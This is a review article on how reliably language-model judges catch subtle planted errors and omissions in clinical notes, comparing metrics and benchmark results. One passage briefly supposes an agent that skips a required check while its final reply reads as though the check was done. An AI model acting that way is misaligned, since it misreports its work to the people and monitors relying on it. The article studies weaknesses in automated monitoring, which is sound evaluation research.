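# How reliably language-model judges detect subtle errors: missed errors, abstention and the stability of their biases

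## What a judge does when it checks for a subtle error, and how it is scored

A large language model (LLM) is a program that generates text by predicting likely sequences of words. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to assess a text, usually one written by another model, and return a verdict. The prompt contains instructions and the text to assess, and the judge generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text.

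The prompt may contain much more than that. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical examination of using language models as judges, lists the evaluation criteria, the item to assess and, optionally, a reference to compare it with. The criteria are often a rubric that describes what earns each mark. In medicine, the reference may be a source document, such as the transcript of the consultation that a doctor's note describes. The judge can then check the note against the transcript. Without a transcript, it has only the medical knowledge the model picked up in training and any inconsistencies within the note.

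The judge returns a yes or no, a score, a label or a choice between two texts, often with an explanation. If the prompt allows it, the judge can also abstain with a verdict such as "cannot judge". Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, had models check clinical notes and asked for exactly four lines: a quotation from the note as evidence, a short analysis, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a final "Yes" or "No" on whether the note contains an error. Models commonly generate text with some randomness, so the same judge with the same prompt may return a different verdict on the next run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, therefore defines a judgement as a random draw. A full description of a judge includes its verdict distribution, which is how often it gives each possible verdict across a set of texts or across repeated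 runs on one text.

### Where the practice came from

Automatic metrics that predate LLM judges, such as BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words a machine's text shares with a reference text. They need little computation but don't detect small contradictions. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a comparison by Brake and Schaaf of two systems that write clinical notes. Human reviewers found that one system contradicted itself on age, gender and body parts much more often than the other, but the two systems' automatic scores were nearly identical.

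Human reviewers are slow, though, and they disagree with one another. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a benchmark in which GPT-4 graded other models' answers. According to Yagubyan, they found that its verdicts matched human preferences well in aggregate, although an answer's position and length influenced them. In G-Eval, which Liu and colleagues published the same year, the model first writes out how it will apply each criterion, then fills in a rating form. Model judges can save a great deal of labour. In one study that Genovese and colleagues review, a judge assessed a summary of patient records in 22 seconds, while physicians took around ten minutes.

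Judges now rank models on public leaderboards, score benchmarks and monitor systems in use. AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard check on such a note as a second model that reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. Developers use similar checks on software agents, where a judge reads the user's request and the agent's final reply and decides whether the agent did the job. Judges are also used in training. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) cites Doctor-R1, a clinical agent trained with a reward that an LLM judge assigned turn by turn, partly for safety. Errors in a judge's verdicts can then end up in the trained model's behaviour.

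### What makes an error subtle

A general impression of quality helps a judge a lot in picking the better of two chatbot answers, but only a little in finding a subtle error. The text is fluent and nearly all of it is right, except for one changed fact, one omission, or one claim stated more strongly than the source allows.

Zhang and Beheshti give a clinical example in which two notes describe the same patient and differ only in the sentence about the bacterium behind the infection. The correct note has *Haemophilus influenzae* and the flawed one has *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Both bacteria commonly cause respiratory infections, so the wrong name is plausible, and a reader has to compare it with the patient's findings to notice the error. A strengthened claim can be just as hard to notice. Fox and colleagues found a consultation in which the clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion"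 and the note recorded a definite diagnosis. When the error is an omission, the note has no wrong sentence for a reader to find.

### Catching more errors by flagging more texts

A judge's detection rate, called sensitivity or recall in other fields, is the share of flawed texts that it flags. A high detection rate alone is very weak evidence that a judge can tell flawed texts from correct ones, because a judge that answered "error" every time would reach 100%. The detection rate should therefore be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of correct texts that the judge flags. Together, the two rates are the judge's operating point.

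Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint stimuli, explains why the two rates tend to move together. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction. On each trial, an observer must decide whether a signal is present. The amount of evidence varies between trials because of noise. It is higher on average when there is a signal, but the distributions of the amounts with and without a signal overlap. The observer answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds a level called the criterion. A correct "present" is a hit, and a mistaken one is a false alarm.

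The detection rate then depends on how far apart the distributions lie and where the observer puts the criterion. Psychologists call the distance between the distributions sensitivity, but separation is a safer term because sensitivity can also mean the detection rate. The observer can move the criterion at will, for instance because a miss is worse than a false alarm, without changing the separation. A judge with a lower criterion flags more of the flawed texts but also more of the correct ones.

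In the simplest version of the theory both distributions are normal curves of equal width, and *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, a paper on human vision, gives the usual formula for the distance between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A judge with 80% detection and 65% false alarms has a d′ of 0.84 − 0.39, or about 0.46. On the same assumptions, a judge with 95% detection and 88% false alarms has about the same d′, and so does one with 20% detection and 10% false alarms. Someone who saw only the detection rates would think these three judges were very different.

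Skinner and Giesbrecht, who write about people watching for rare targets over long periods, also explain how to tell the two causes apart. If the detection rate falls and false alarms rise, separation has shrunk. If both fall, the observer has become more cautious. Distinguishing the causes therefore requires both rates.

The wording of the prompt can shift an LLM judge's criterion. Fox and colleagues ran two nearly identical prompts on 156 clinical texts with one error each and 144 without any. One of the prompts also asked whether the text was complete, though the errors were all substitutions and no facts were missing. With that prompt, detection rose from 87.8% to 96.8%, but false alarms also rose from 52.8% to 72.9%. The judge separated flawed texts from correct ones about equally well with both prompts. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen flawed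 text scores worse than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half, was 0.800 with one prompt and 0.811 with the other. When Fox and colleagues set the threshold for each prompt so that false alarms stood at 10%, detection was the same to three decimal places.

This last comparison requires a judge that returns scores. Researchers can then try every threshold, such as flagging scores of "7 or below" or "8 or below", and see the whole range of operating points. A judge that answers yes or no gives them only one point, and a d′ computed from it depends on the assumption about normal curves.

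### Planted errors and clean twins

To measure either rate, researchers need to know which texts contain errors. Asking experts is expensive, and experts may miss subtle errors too. Researchers can instead start with a text they have checked as correct and plant one error of a known type in a known place. The unaltered text is called the clean twin. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) traces the idea to mutation testing in software engineering, where programmers have for half a century inserted known defects into code to see whether their tests catch them.

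The judge assesses the flawed text and its clean twin separately, with nothing in the prompt to show that they are a pair, and the researcher matches the verdicts afterwards. Since the twins share their topic, length and any odd phrasing, a shared feature that triggers a false flag in one will tend to do so in the other. A difference between the two verdicts is therefore fairly good evidence that the planted error caused it. The judge could still be reacting to signs of editing rather than to the error, so Ghafouri includes a set of harmless edits, such as a reordered field or an extra trailing zero, to guard against this.

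The design depends on the twin being clean. If an unnoticed error remains in it, a correct flag will count as a false alarm. Fox and colleagues had to repair clinicians' own reference notes before using them, because the notes departed from the transcripts. Pairing also doesn't address Mohammadi's more general worry that planted errors may differ in kind and in mixture from the errors that models make by themselves.

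*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) distinguishes judges that evaluate model-written text from models that annotate other text. By this definition, a clinical study that uses altered notes no model wrote is strictly a test of annotation. Finding the error is much the same task, but such a study cannot show whether a judge is more lenient toward text written by other models.

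### One hundred pairs, scored several ways

A yes-or-no judge can do four things with a pair. It can flag only the flawed text, which is the fully correct outcome, or flag both, or flag neither, or flag only the clean one and so get the pair exactly backwards. Take an invented judge and 100 pairs:

| Outcome | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Flags both texts | 60 |
| Flags neither text | 15 |
| Flags only the flawed text | 20 |
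| Flags only the clean text | 5 |

The judge flags 60 + 20 = 80 of the flawed texts, so the detection rate is 80%. It flags 60 + 5 = 65 of the clean ones, so the false-alarm rate is 65%.

Many benchmarks report F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right. Of this judge's 145 flags, 80 are right, so its precision is 0.55. With a detection rate of 0.80, its F1 is 0.65. Zhang and Beheshti observe that, under standard practice, scores around this level would count as moderate performance. They also prove that a judge that answers "error" to everything scores 2/3 on a balanced set, which is slightly better than the invented judge's 0.65.

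The both-correct rate is the share of pairs in which the judge flags the flawed text and passes its clean twin, here 20%. A coin flip would get 25% of pairs right, but it would also get 25% backwards, flagging the clean text and passing the flawed one, while this judge gets only 5% backwards. The judge's two verdicts differ in 25 pairs and are correct in 20 of them, so the low both-correct rate doesn't mean the judge is worse than a coin at telling the texts apart. The rate is low because the judge gives the same verdict with and without the error in the other 75 pairs. For this reason, Zhang and Beheshti also report the ratio of the both-correct rate to the rate that independent verdicts would produce. The both-correct rate can't exceed the detection rate or the share of clean texts that the judge passes, whichever is lower, and here that limit is 35%.

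The flag-rate difference is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15, and a judge that flags at random would be expected to score 0. The pairs give the same result, (20 − 5)/100, because pairs with two identical verdicts cancel out. Ghafouri prefers this measure to the plain detection rate because it counts only the flags that the error itself causes. In Mohammadi's experiments, a judge with 8 billion parameters flagged 99% of the faulty agent runs and all 100 of the clean ones, so its flag-rate difference was −0.012 despite its high detection rate.

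Fox and colleagues define paired discrimination as the share of pairs in which the flawed text scores worse than its clean twin, plus half the share of ties. Chance is 0.5. The invented judge has 20 wins and 75 ties in 100 pairs, so it gets (20 + 37.5)/100 = 0.575. For yes-or-no verdicts, paired discrimination always equals 0.5 plus half the flag-rate difference, so the two measures carry the same information. With numeric scores, they can differ. If a judge gives the flawed note an 8 and the clean one a 9, it wins the pair, but a rule that flags only scores of 7 or below would flag neither note. Fox and colleagues regard paired discrimination as an upper limit on ability because nobody who checks a real note has a clean twin to compare it with.

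The names of these measures can mislead readers. Ghafouri and Mohammadi both use "paired discrimination" for the flag-rate difference, so a score of 0.15 in one paper and 0.575 in another could describe the same judge.

| Measure | Invented judge | Coin flip | Always "error" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 65% | 50% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
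| Both-correct rate | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Flag-rate difference | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Paired discrimination | 0.575 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Half of the texts in this example contain an error, but in practice the share may be far lower. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate do not depend on this share, but precision and F1 do. If 5% of texts contained an error, then in every thousand texts the invented judge would flag 40 of the 50 flawed ones and roughly 618 of the 950 correct ones, so about one flag in sixteen would be right.

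### Detection, doubt and repeatability

All of these measures concern whether a judge detects the error. Anyone who acts on its verdicts also needs to know whether it flags the cases it cannot settle and whether it goes wrong in the same way each time. A judge can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

A yes-or-no format gives a judge no way to mark a case as doubtful. Zhang and Beheshti's standard prompt told the models to answer "No" if they could not quote the exact words that were wrong, and their cautious prompt told them to prefer "no error" when a note was ambiguous. A doubtful note and a sound one could therefore get the same verdict, and only the confidence line could distinguish them. Abstention is the right verdict when the judge lacks the information to decide. This happens if an agent skips a required check, its final reply reads as it would have if the check had been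 done, and the judge receives only that reply. Abstentions need to be counted separately, because counting them as "no error" understates the judge's ability to detect errors, and excluding them overstates it.

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict often removes random slips, but no number of repeats will remove a systematic miss, a kind of error that the judge overlooks again and again. Yagubyan separates several layers of stability: repeated runs, fixed biases, prompt wording and different judge models. Stability across runs is weak evidence of accuracy. When Fox and colleagues ran eight judge designs three times each, the verdict on a given note was the same from run to run 93.2% of the time, but the designs performed close to chance on missing facts.

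## Planted errors in clinical notes: one altered sentence

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) is the first public benchmark for finding errors in clinical notes, and much of the later work on planted errors in medicine builds on it. Each of its 3,848 texts is either correct or contains exactly one error, which can be a wrong diagnosis, management step, drug, treatment or causal organism.

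Most of the texts (3,360) began as medical board exam questions, which describe a patient and offer several answers. Four annotators with medical backgrounds worked the right answer into the description to make a correct note, or a wrong answer to make a flawed one. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students altered half of these by replacing a term with a similar but incorrect one, and each change had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful reader can therefore catch the hospital errors from the note itself, which is not guaranteed for the exam errors.

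Two doctors read 569 of the test notes without seeing the answers. One was right about whether a note contained an error 79.6% of the time, and the other 71.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 2024 models in the comparison, reached 70.2%. OpenAI's o1-preview flagged between 93% and 100% of the flawed notes, depending on the type of error, which is more than either doctor flagged. But its accuracy was only 67.5%, because it also flagged many correct notes.

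The doctors are only a rough benchmark. On the hospital notes, one doctor correctly judged whether a note contained an error 76% of the time but identified the right sentence only 42% of the time, so this doctor often objected to something other than the planted error. In one of the exam notes, a woman with heartburn and low haemoglobin gets a stool test, but the reference answer is an endoscopy. One doctor objected instead to a missing follow-up after an old cervical biopsy, and the other found no error.

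### Two successors, and some doubtful clean notes

*MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to Chinese and Arabic. It kept MEDEC's five error types and added five more: laboratory values, physiology, histology, anatomy and epidemiology. Language models helped turn exam questions into notes, and two clinicians reviewed all 2,506. The review found problems such as outdated procedures in about 12% of the Arabic notes. Detection accuracy varied widely between models. On the English notes, Doubao-1.5 reached 77.9%, GPT-4o 59.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 51.4%.

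*MedRECT* (Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa, 2025) relied much more on automation. Two language models wrote notes from Japanese licensing exams, and other models then attempted them in eleven configurations. Iwase and colleagues kept only the notes that one to seven configurations got fully right. Gemini 2.5 Pro then screened these, leaving 663. The first author, a medical student, inspected the samples, but no clinicians checked them systematically. The absolute scores on this set partly reflect which notes the difficulty filter let through.

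They also applied the screen to MS-Test, the 597 exam-based notes in MEDEC's test set. It rejected 139, most often because the error was ambiguous. One supposedly correct note gave a patient's height as "166 cm (5 ft 40 in)", and another had a cholesterol value that was inconsistent with the note's other values. The screener is an LLM judge, so 139 is not a confirmed count of defective notes. Even so, some of the flags counted below as false alarms are probably correct.

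### Models from 2025 on the MEDEC exam notes

Iwase and colleagues also ran newer models on all 597 notes. The two MEDEC doctors had read only some of these notes, and scored 81.3% and 68.9% on the ones they read. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 scored between the two doctors, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below both. These models are more than a year old, and their successors may do better.

MS-Test has 311 flawed notes and 286 clean ones, so accuracy and F1 together are enough to work back to each model's approximate operating point:

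| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Detection rate (derived) | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.0% | 0.783 | 87% | 38% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.9% | 0.726 | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 71.7% | 0.780 | 96% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% | 0.737 | 88% | 56% |

GPT-5 missed very few errors but flagged more than half of the clean notes. GPT-4.1, an older model that does not reason step by step before answering, was more accurate because it flagged far fewer notes. But under the normal-curve formula, GPT-5 has a d′ of about 1.7 and GPT-4.1 about 1.2. GPT-5 seems to be better at telling notes with errors from clean ones, but less accurate because its criterion for flagging is very low.

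### Fifteen open models on matched pairs

Most flawed notes have a matching version without the error, but these scores are calculated without using those pairs. Zhang and Beheshti built their study on them. They tested 15 open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They chose open-weight models, which anyone can download, because a hospital can run them without sending patient data elsewhere. Their notes came from MS-Test, the English and Chinese parts of MedErrBench, and the Japanese part of MedRECT.

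The notes in MEDEC are not labelled as pairs, so the researchers matched each flawed note to the clean note that shared the most words with it, and found matches for 286 of the 311. The other sets gave 104 English, 100 Chinese and 190 Japanese pairs, though the Japanese pairs contain only 105 different clean notes. Each model read every note on its own, under a standard and a cautious prompt. It ran twice with each prompt, once choosing the most likely word at every step and once with some randomness. There were four runs per model and test set, or 240 in all.

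Averaged over the four sets, 13 of the 15 models had a both-correct rate below the 25% expected from coin flips. The table shows eight of the models. The last column estimates how often a model got a pair backwards, flagging only the clean note. It is calculated from the other three columns as the both-correct rate minus the flag-rate difference.

| Model | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Both-correct rate | Backwards (estimate) |
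|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 48.6% | 28.0% | 7% |
| UltraMedical 70B | 47.0% | 26.5% | 25.7% | 5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 61.2% | 44.0% | 23.1% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 63.6% | 48.6% | 20.0% | 5% |
| Qwen 3-8B | 56.4% | 50.6% | 12.1% | 6% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 79.0% | 10.2% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.8% | 89.1% | 7.1% | 7% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 92.8% | 4.6% | 3% |

Zhang and Beheshti's description of the 13 models as below random pairwise discrimination is too strong for several of them. A coin flipped for each note would get 25% of pairs right, but it would also get 25% backwards. Llama 3.1-70B gets 20% right and only about 5% backwards, so its two verdicts differ in only about a quarter of pairs, but when they do, they are correct roughly four times in five. The description fits Mistral 7B and Gemma 3-4B better. Gemma 3-4B caught 94.2% of the errors, but its specificity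 (the share of clean notes it passed) was only 7.2%, so the error made almost no difference to its verdicts.

Larger models did somewhat better, though not reliably. The Qwen models scored 17.0% at 4 billion parameters, 12.1% at 8 billion and 28.0% at 32 billion. Medical training helped in four of five comparisons between models of similar size. MedGemma 27B, for example, had more than twice the both-correct rate of Gemma 3-27B. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Iwase and colleagues found a general advantage for medical models, but both compared them with leading general models, several of which are much larger.

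### Why F1 can rank the weakest judges first

On a set with equal numbers of flawed and clean notes, F1 can be written in terms of the detection rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

F1 = 2H / (1 + H + F)

Suppose a judge cannot tell the notes apart, so that H and F are equal. If it flags half of the notes at random, its F1 is 0.50 and its expected both-correct rate is 25%. Flagging 90% at random raises its F1 to 0.64 but lowers its expected both-correct rate to 9%.

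The fall is unavoidable. The pairs a judge gets right are a subset of those in which it flagged the flawed note, and also of those in which it passed the clean one, so

both-correct rate ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

where sensitivity is the detection rate. A judge that flags 90% of clean notes cannot get more than 10% of pairs right, however many errors it catches.

Mistral 7B, Gemma 3-4B and Llama 3.2-3B got the best F1 scores of the 15 models on MS-Test, but they got the fewest pairs right, with both-correct rates between 4.5% and 5.9%. Averaged over the four runs, all three scored below 0.685, the F1 a judge would get on this set by answering "error" every time. UltraMedical 70B had the highest both-correct rate of the 15 models. In one run with the cautious prompt, its flag-rate difference was about twice that of Gemma 3-4B, but it flagged only 10.6% of the notes and got an F1 of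 0.26, against 0.68 for Gemma.

On the Chinese and Japanese sets, too, the top three models by F1 were all different from the top three by both-correct rate, but on the English part of MedErrBench two models were in both groups. Across all 60 combinations of model and test set, the share of notes flagged correlated at +0.85 with F1 and at −0.49 with the both-correct rate, so in this range of ability F1 mostly measures how often a judge flags an error. F1 and the both-correct rate were almost uncorrelated (−0.06).

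The same arithmetic gives rough ranges for the larger commercial models on pairs. The both-correct rate is at least the flag-rate difference, because the backwards rate cannot be negative. Together with the bound above, this puts GPT-5 between about 41% and 45% on MS-Test, Claude Sonnet 4 between 33% and 44%, o3 between 49% and 62%, and GPT-4.1 between 46% and 69%. These ranges could be off by a few points, since 25 of the flawed notes have no twin. The one commercial model that Zhang and Beheshti measured directly, GPT-5 mini, got 42.3% of pairs right in two runs on MS-Test, compared with 24.3% for the best open model. Stronger models do better, but GPT-5 would still fail more than half of the pairs.

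### Correlated verdicts within a pair

To measure how far a judge's two verdicts on a pair depend on each other, Zhang and Beheshti use the independence ratio:

independence ratio = both-correct rate / (sensitivity × specificity)

The invented judge from the previous section flagged 80% of the flawed notes and passed 35% of the clean ones. If its verdicts on the two notes in a pair were independent, it would get 0.80 × 0.35 = 28% of pairs right. It got 20%, so its ratio of actual to expected accuracy is 0.71. Zhang and Beheshti found a mean ratio of 0.73, and all 60 combinations of model and test set fell below 1. The mean for each test set ranged from 0.62 on the Chinese notes to 0.84 on the English MedErrBench notes. GPT-5 mini came closer to independence, at 0.90.

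A ratio below 1 means that a judge that flags one note of a pair is more likely than usual to flag the other. This is expected because the two notes differ by only one sentence. In the Japanese set, another reason is that wrongly flagging a single clean note can make the judge fail several pairs.

The correlation reduces correct and backwards pairs by the same number. If the invented judge's verdicts were independent, it would get 13% of pairs backwards instead of 5%, and its share of correct pairs would also rise by eight points. Its flag-rate difference would stay at 0.15. A low ratio therefore shows how much a judge's verdict depends on what the two notes have in common, but is not in itself evidence of weak separation. It also means that multiplying sensitivity by specificity is not a reliable way to predict how many pairs a judge will get right.

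### Finding the sentence and misjudging it

Both prompts required the model to quote the words it marked as wrong, so Zhang and Beheshti could check what it had flagged. They checked the quotations in pairs where a model had flagged both notes, the most common failure for 13 of the 15 models. A quotation counted as a hit if it matched the altered sentence or covered at least 60% of its words.

On MS-Test, the models quoted the altered sentence of the flawed note in an average of 70% of these pairs, with a range of 46% to 87% across models. Picking a sentence at random would give 12.6%. A second method, which ranked the note's sentences by how close they were in meaning to the quotation, gave 65% to 67%. Zhang and Beheshti conclude that the models find the right sentence but then fail to judge it correctly.

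That conclusion fits some of these pairs better than others. In a mean of 38% of the pairs, the model also quoted the corresponding sentence of the clean note. It objected to both the wrong bacterium and the right one, which is a clear failure of judgement. In most of the remaining hits, it quoted the altered sentence in the flawed note but something else in the clean one, so it may have caught the planted error properly and then raised a separate, unfounded objection to the clean note.

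Some of the hits may come from models simply quoting the most prominent medical claim in a note, as Zhang and Beheshti acknowledge. In notes built from exam questions, the altered sentence usually gives the diagnosis or the treatment, so a model doing this would often quote it. The hit rate also varied with the notes, averaging 87% on the English MedErrBench notes but 42% on the Japanese ones, where longer passages made the matching less precise.

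Studies also disagree about how well models locate errors. In Zhang and Beheshti's pairs from the English MedErrBench notes, MedGemma 27B quoted the altered sentence 95% of the time, counting only pairs in which it had flagged both notes. When Ma and colleagues ran the same model on those notes, it gave the right yes-or-no verdict for 54.3% of them and the right location for only 24.5%. The two studies also used different prompts and scoring, but the gap is large enough to suggest that how well a model locates an error depends a good deal on how one asks.

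A training experiment in MedRECT provides better support for the distinction. Iwase and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B (trained it further) on notes with and without errors. On MS-Test, the share of flawed notes in which it identified the right sentence rose from 77.5% to 90.6%, but its accuracy in deciding whether a note had an error at all rose only from 60.5% to 62.0%. GPT-5 similarly identified the right sentence in 90.7% of the flawed notes but flagged more than half of the clean ones.

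One such false alarm involved a clean note about a woman with muscle weakness and a rash. After routine blood tests came back normal, her doctors diagnosed dermatomyositis, an inflammatory muscle disease. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both flagged the diagnosis sentence and rewrote it to include raised muscle enzymes. These would be typical of the disease, but leaving them out made the original sentence less complete, not wrong.

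### The same judge with a different bias

A hospital that knew its judge flagged too many notes could try to correct for this, such as by raising the threshold, but that would require the bias to be stable. Zhang and Beheshti called a model biased toward "error" if it flagged at least 60% of the notes in a set, biased toward "no error" if it flagged fewer than 40%, and balanced in between. Eight of the 15 models changed category from one test set to another. Qwen 3-8B, for example, flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

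Zhang and Beheshti attribute this to language, but their results suggest other causes as well. Four models changed category between the two English sets. Llama 3.1-70B, for instance, flagged 50% of the MS-Test notes and 78% of the English MedErrBench notes. The sets differ in their error types and in how their makers wrote the notes, and each language has its own source material, so the design can't separate these influences. Even within a language, a flag rate measured on one set of notes is a poor guide to the rate on another.

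The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. On at least one test set, seven of the 15 models were biased toward "error" under the standard prompt and toward "no error" under the cautious one. On MS-Test, Qwen 3-8B flagged 85.9% of the notes with the standard prompt and 14.1% with the cautious one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 53% and 51% respectively, so the cautious prompt changed which answer the model favored but left its accuracy close to chance.

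Such a shift can greatly change the both-correct rate of a model with some real ability. On the English MedErrBench notes, Llama 3.1-70B's rate ranged from 9.0% to 45.2% over the four runs. With the standard prompt and some randomness, it flagged 99% of the flawed notes and 86% of the clean ones, so it could get very few pairs right. The cautious prompt lowered these rates to 85% and 52%. By the normal-curve formula, d′ was about 1.3 with the standard prompt and 1.0 with the cautious one, though the first figure rests on a single missed error. The cautious prompt probably helped by moving the criterion, not by making the model better at telling the notes apart. A low both-correct rate under one prompt may therefore understate what a judge can do under another, although at least 13 of the 15 models stayed below 25% on average with either prompt.

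### How far the results carry

Zhang and Beheshti gave the models no worked examples because, they reasoned, few hospitals would prepare any. Ma and colleagues found that worked examples raised the detection accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao-1.5 by 2.5 to 8.5 percentage points, depending on what else the prompt contained. A gain of that size would improve the results of several models in Zhang and Beheshti's study, but it wouldn't make a judge that flags almost every clean note usable.

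The exam questions behind most of these notes are public, and models may have seen them in training. Ben Abacha and colleagues suspected this of o1-preview, which scored 73% on the exam notes and 58% on the private hospital notes. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower on the exam notes (68%) than on the hospital notes (75%), so the evidence is mixed. Prior exposure would be more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so it could help explain a strong result such as GPT-5 mini's, but not the weak results of most open models.

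The errors are a narrow sample. *MEDIC* (2024), an evaluation framework for clinical language models, lists MEDEC's restriction to one error per note as a limitation. A real note may have several errors or, far more often, none. All the pairs in Zhang and Beheshti's study also use substitutions, so the flawed note contains a wrong statement that a model can quote. Their rule that a model must answer "No" unless it can quote the error would require a judge to pass a note whose only fault is a missing fact.

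Finally, the judge sees only the note, and reasonable doctors may disagree about whether the findings in it support the diagnosis. A transcript can at least show what the patient and the clinician said. Fox and colleagues, who also re-ran a judge on MEDEC, gave judges the transcript and removed facts from the note.

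## Planted omissions: facts that are missing from a note

AI scribes often leave out something that the patient or the clinician said. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, ran eight standardised consultations through seven commercial scribes and compared the notes with human-checked transcripts. Omissions were the most common error. In three other audits cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up 54% to 86.3% of all errors. MEDEC contains only substitutions, so a judge's score on it doesn't show whether the judge would notice a missing fact.

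To test this, Fox and colleagues built a benchmark of 500 pairs, each with one planted error. They did the work at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and one of the judges they tested comes from the company's production system. They have released the pairs, the prompts and the judges' verdicts.

### Why clinicians' notes could not be the answer key

Several public collections pair consultations with notes that clinicians wrote, and researchers usually score a machine's note against the clinician's. A benchmark of omissions can use the clinician's note as the clean version only if that note isn't missing any important facts.

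Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 such notes with their transcripts and told it to accept valid paraphrase. The notes came from PriMock57, which records British clinicians with actors as patients, and ACI-Bench, a set of simulated American consultations. In every note, the model found at least one discrepancy that could change the patient's care or a reader's understanding of the patient, with an average of 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. The counts don't show that the clinicians documented badly, because they depend on a single model applying a strict standard and PriMock57's notes are terse by design. But they do mean that the notes can't serve as error-free controls for copies with planted omissions.

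The transcript therefore became the reference. Claude Opus 5 read each transcript without seeing any note and listed the facts a complete note should contain, each with a short supporting quotation. Three more model calls checked the list for facts the transcript didn't support, for trivia or important gaps, and for anything that could only have come from outside the transcript. A list with serious problems was revised once, and the researchers dropped it if the problems remained.

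They checked this procedure on 27 consultations that already had a list of facts written by people. The model found 646 of the 650 facts on those lists, but its own lists averaged 42 facts, compared with 24 on the human lists. A further pass kept only the facts a competent clinician would fault the note for omitting, which reduced the average to between 25 and 33, depending on the source. This standard is still stricter than ordinary practice, where a good short note can leave out some of these facts.

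Finally, a model used the list and the transcript to correct each clinician's note with as few edits as possible. The corrected notes served as the clean twins. Seventeen of the 98 still failed the strictest check, and the researchers kept and logged them.

### Removing one fact

A fact can be hard to remove from a clinical note because the note may state it more than once. Fox and colleagues located 1,791 facts in the clean notes, and 32% of them appeared in more than one place. For example, an examination finding may appear under "Examination" and again in the reasoning behind the diagnosis.

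The researchers found every place in the note that stated the target fact, deleted the relevant words and tidied the grammar. Two models from different companies then checked that the fact had gone, that the other facts remained and that the note still read naturally. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, only 71 passed. In most of the failures, some trace of the fact survived or the note had visibly been cut. Attempts that deliberately left a trace passed more often, in 114 of 151 cases.

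The benchmark keeps both kinds of omission and grades each by how much of the fact remains in the note. In 150 pairs of its evaluation set, the fact is missing entirely. In another 86, a fragment remains, such as a drug without its dose. In the remaining 57, the main statement is gone but the fact is still stated in full elsewhere, as when the examination section no longer records a finding that the diagnosis section still cites.

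Each omission also has a severity grade. An omission is critical if it might change what a clinician does or if it creates a safety risk, as a missing drug allergy would. It is supporting if the missing fact would make the record more complete but probably would not change care, and peripheral if it has no plausible clinical consequence. Two models grading without written definitions agreed only slightly more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models with a written rubric reached 0.66, and the benchmark uses the lower grade where they disagreed. This gave 151 critical omissions, 103 supporting and 39 peripheral.

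For comparison, the evaluation set includes 202 pairs with added or altered content. All 495 pairs share 112 clean twins.

### Eight judges on the same pairs

The main judge was GPT-5.4, which read the transcript and one note at a time. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs, which combined three choices about how to question it. They asked it to check only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether the note left out anything important. They asked for either a yes or no or a score from 0 to 10. They asked either once or eight times, combining the eight answers into an average that limits the influence of extreme ones. In every design, they had the judge answer without reasoning first, to match the cost and speed limits of checks in real use.

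| Told to check | Answer | Calls | Paired discrimination, added or altered | Paired discrimination, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
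| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Paired discrimination (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design gave the note with the omission a lower score than the clean version in 43% of pairs, the same score in 41%, and a higher score in 16%.

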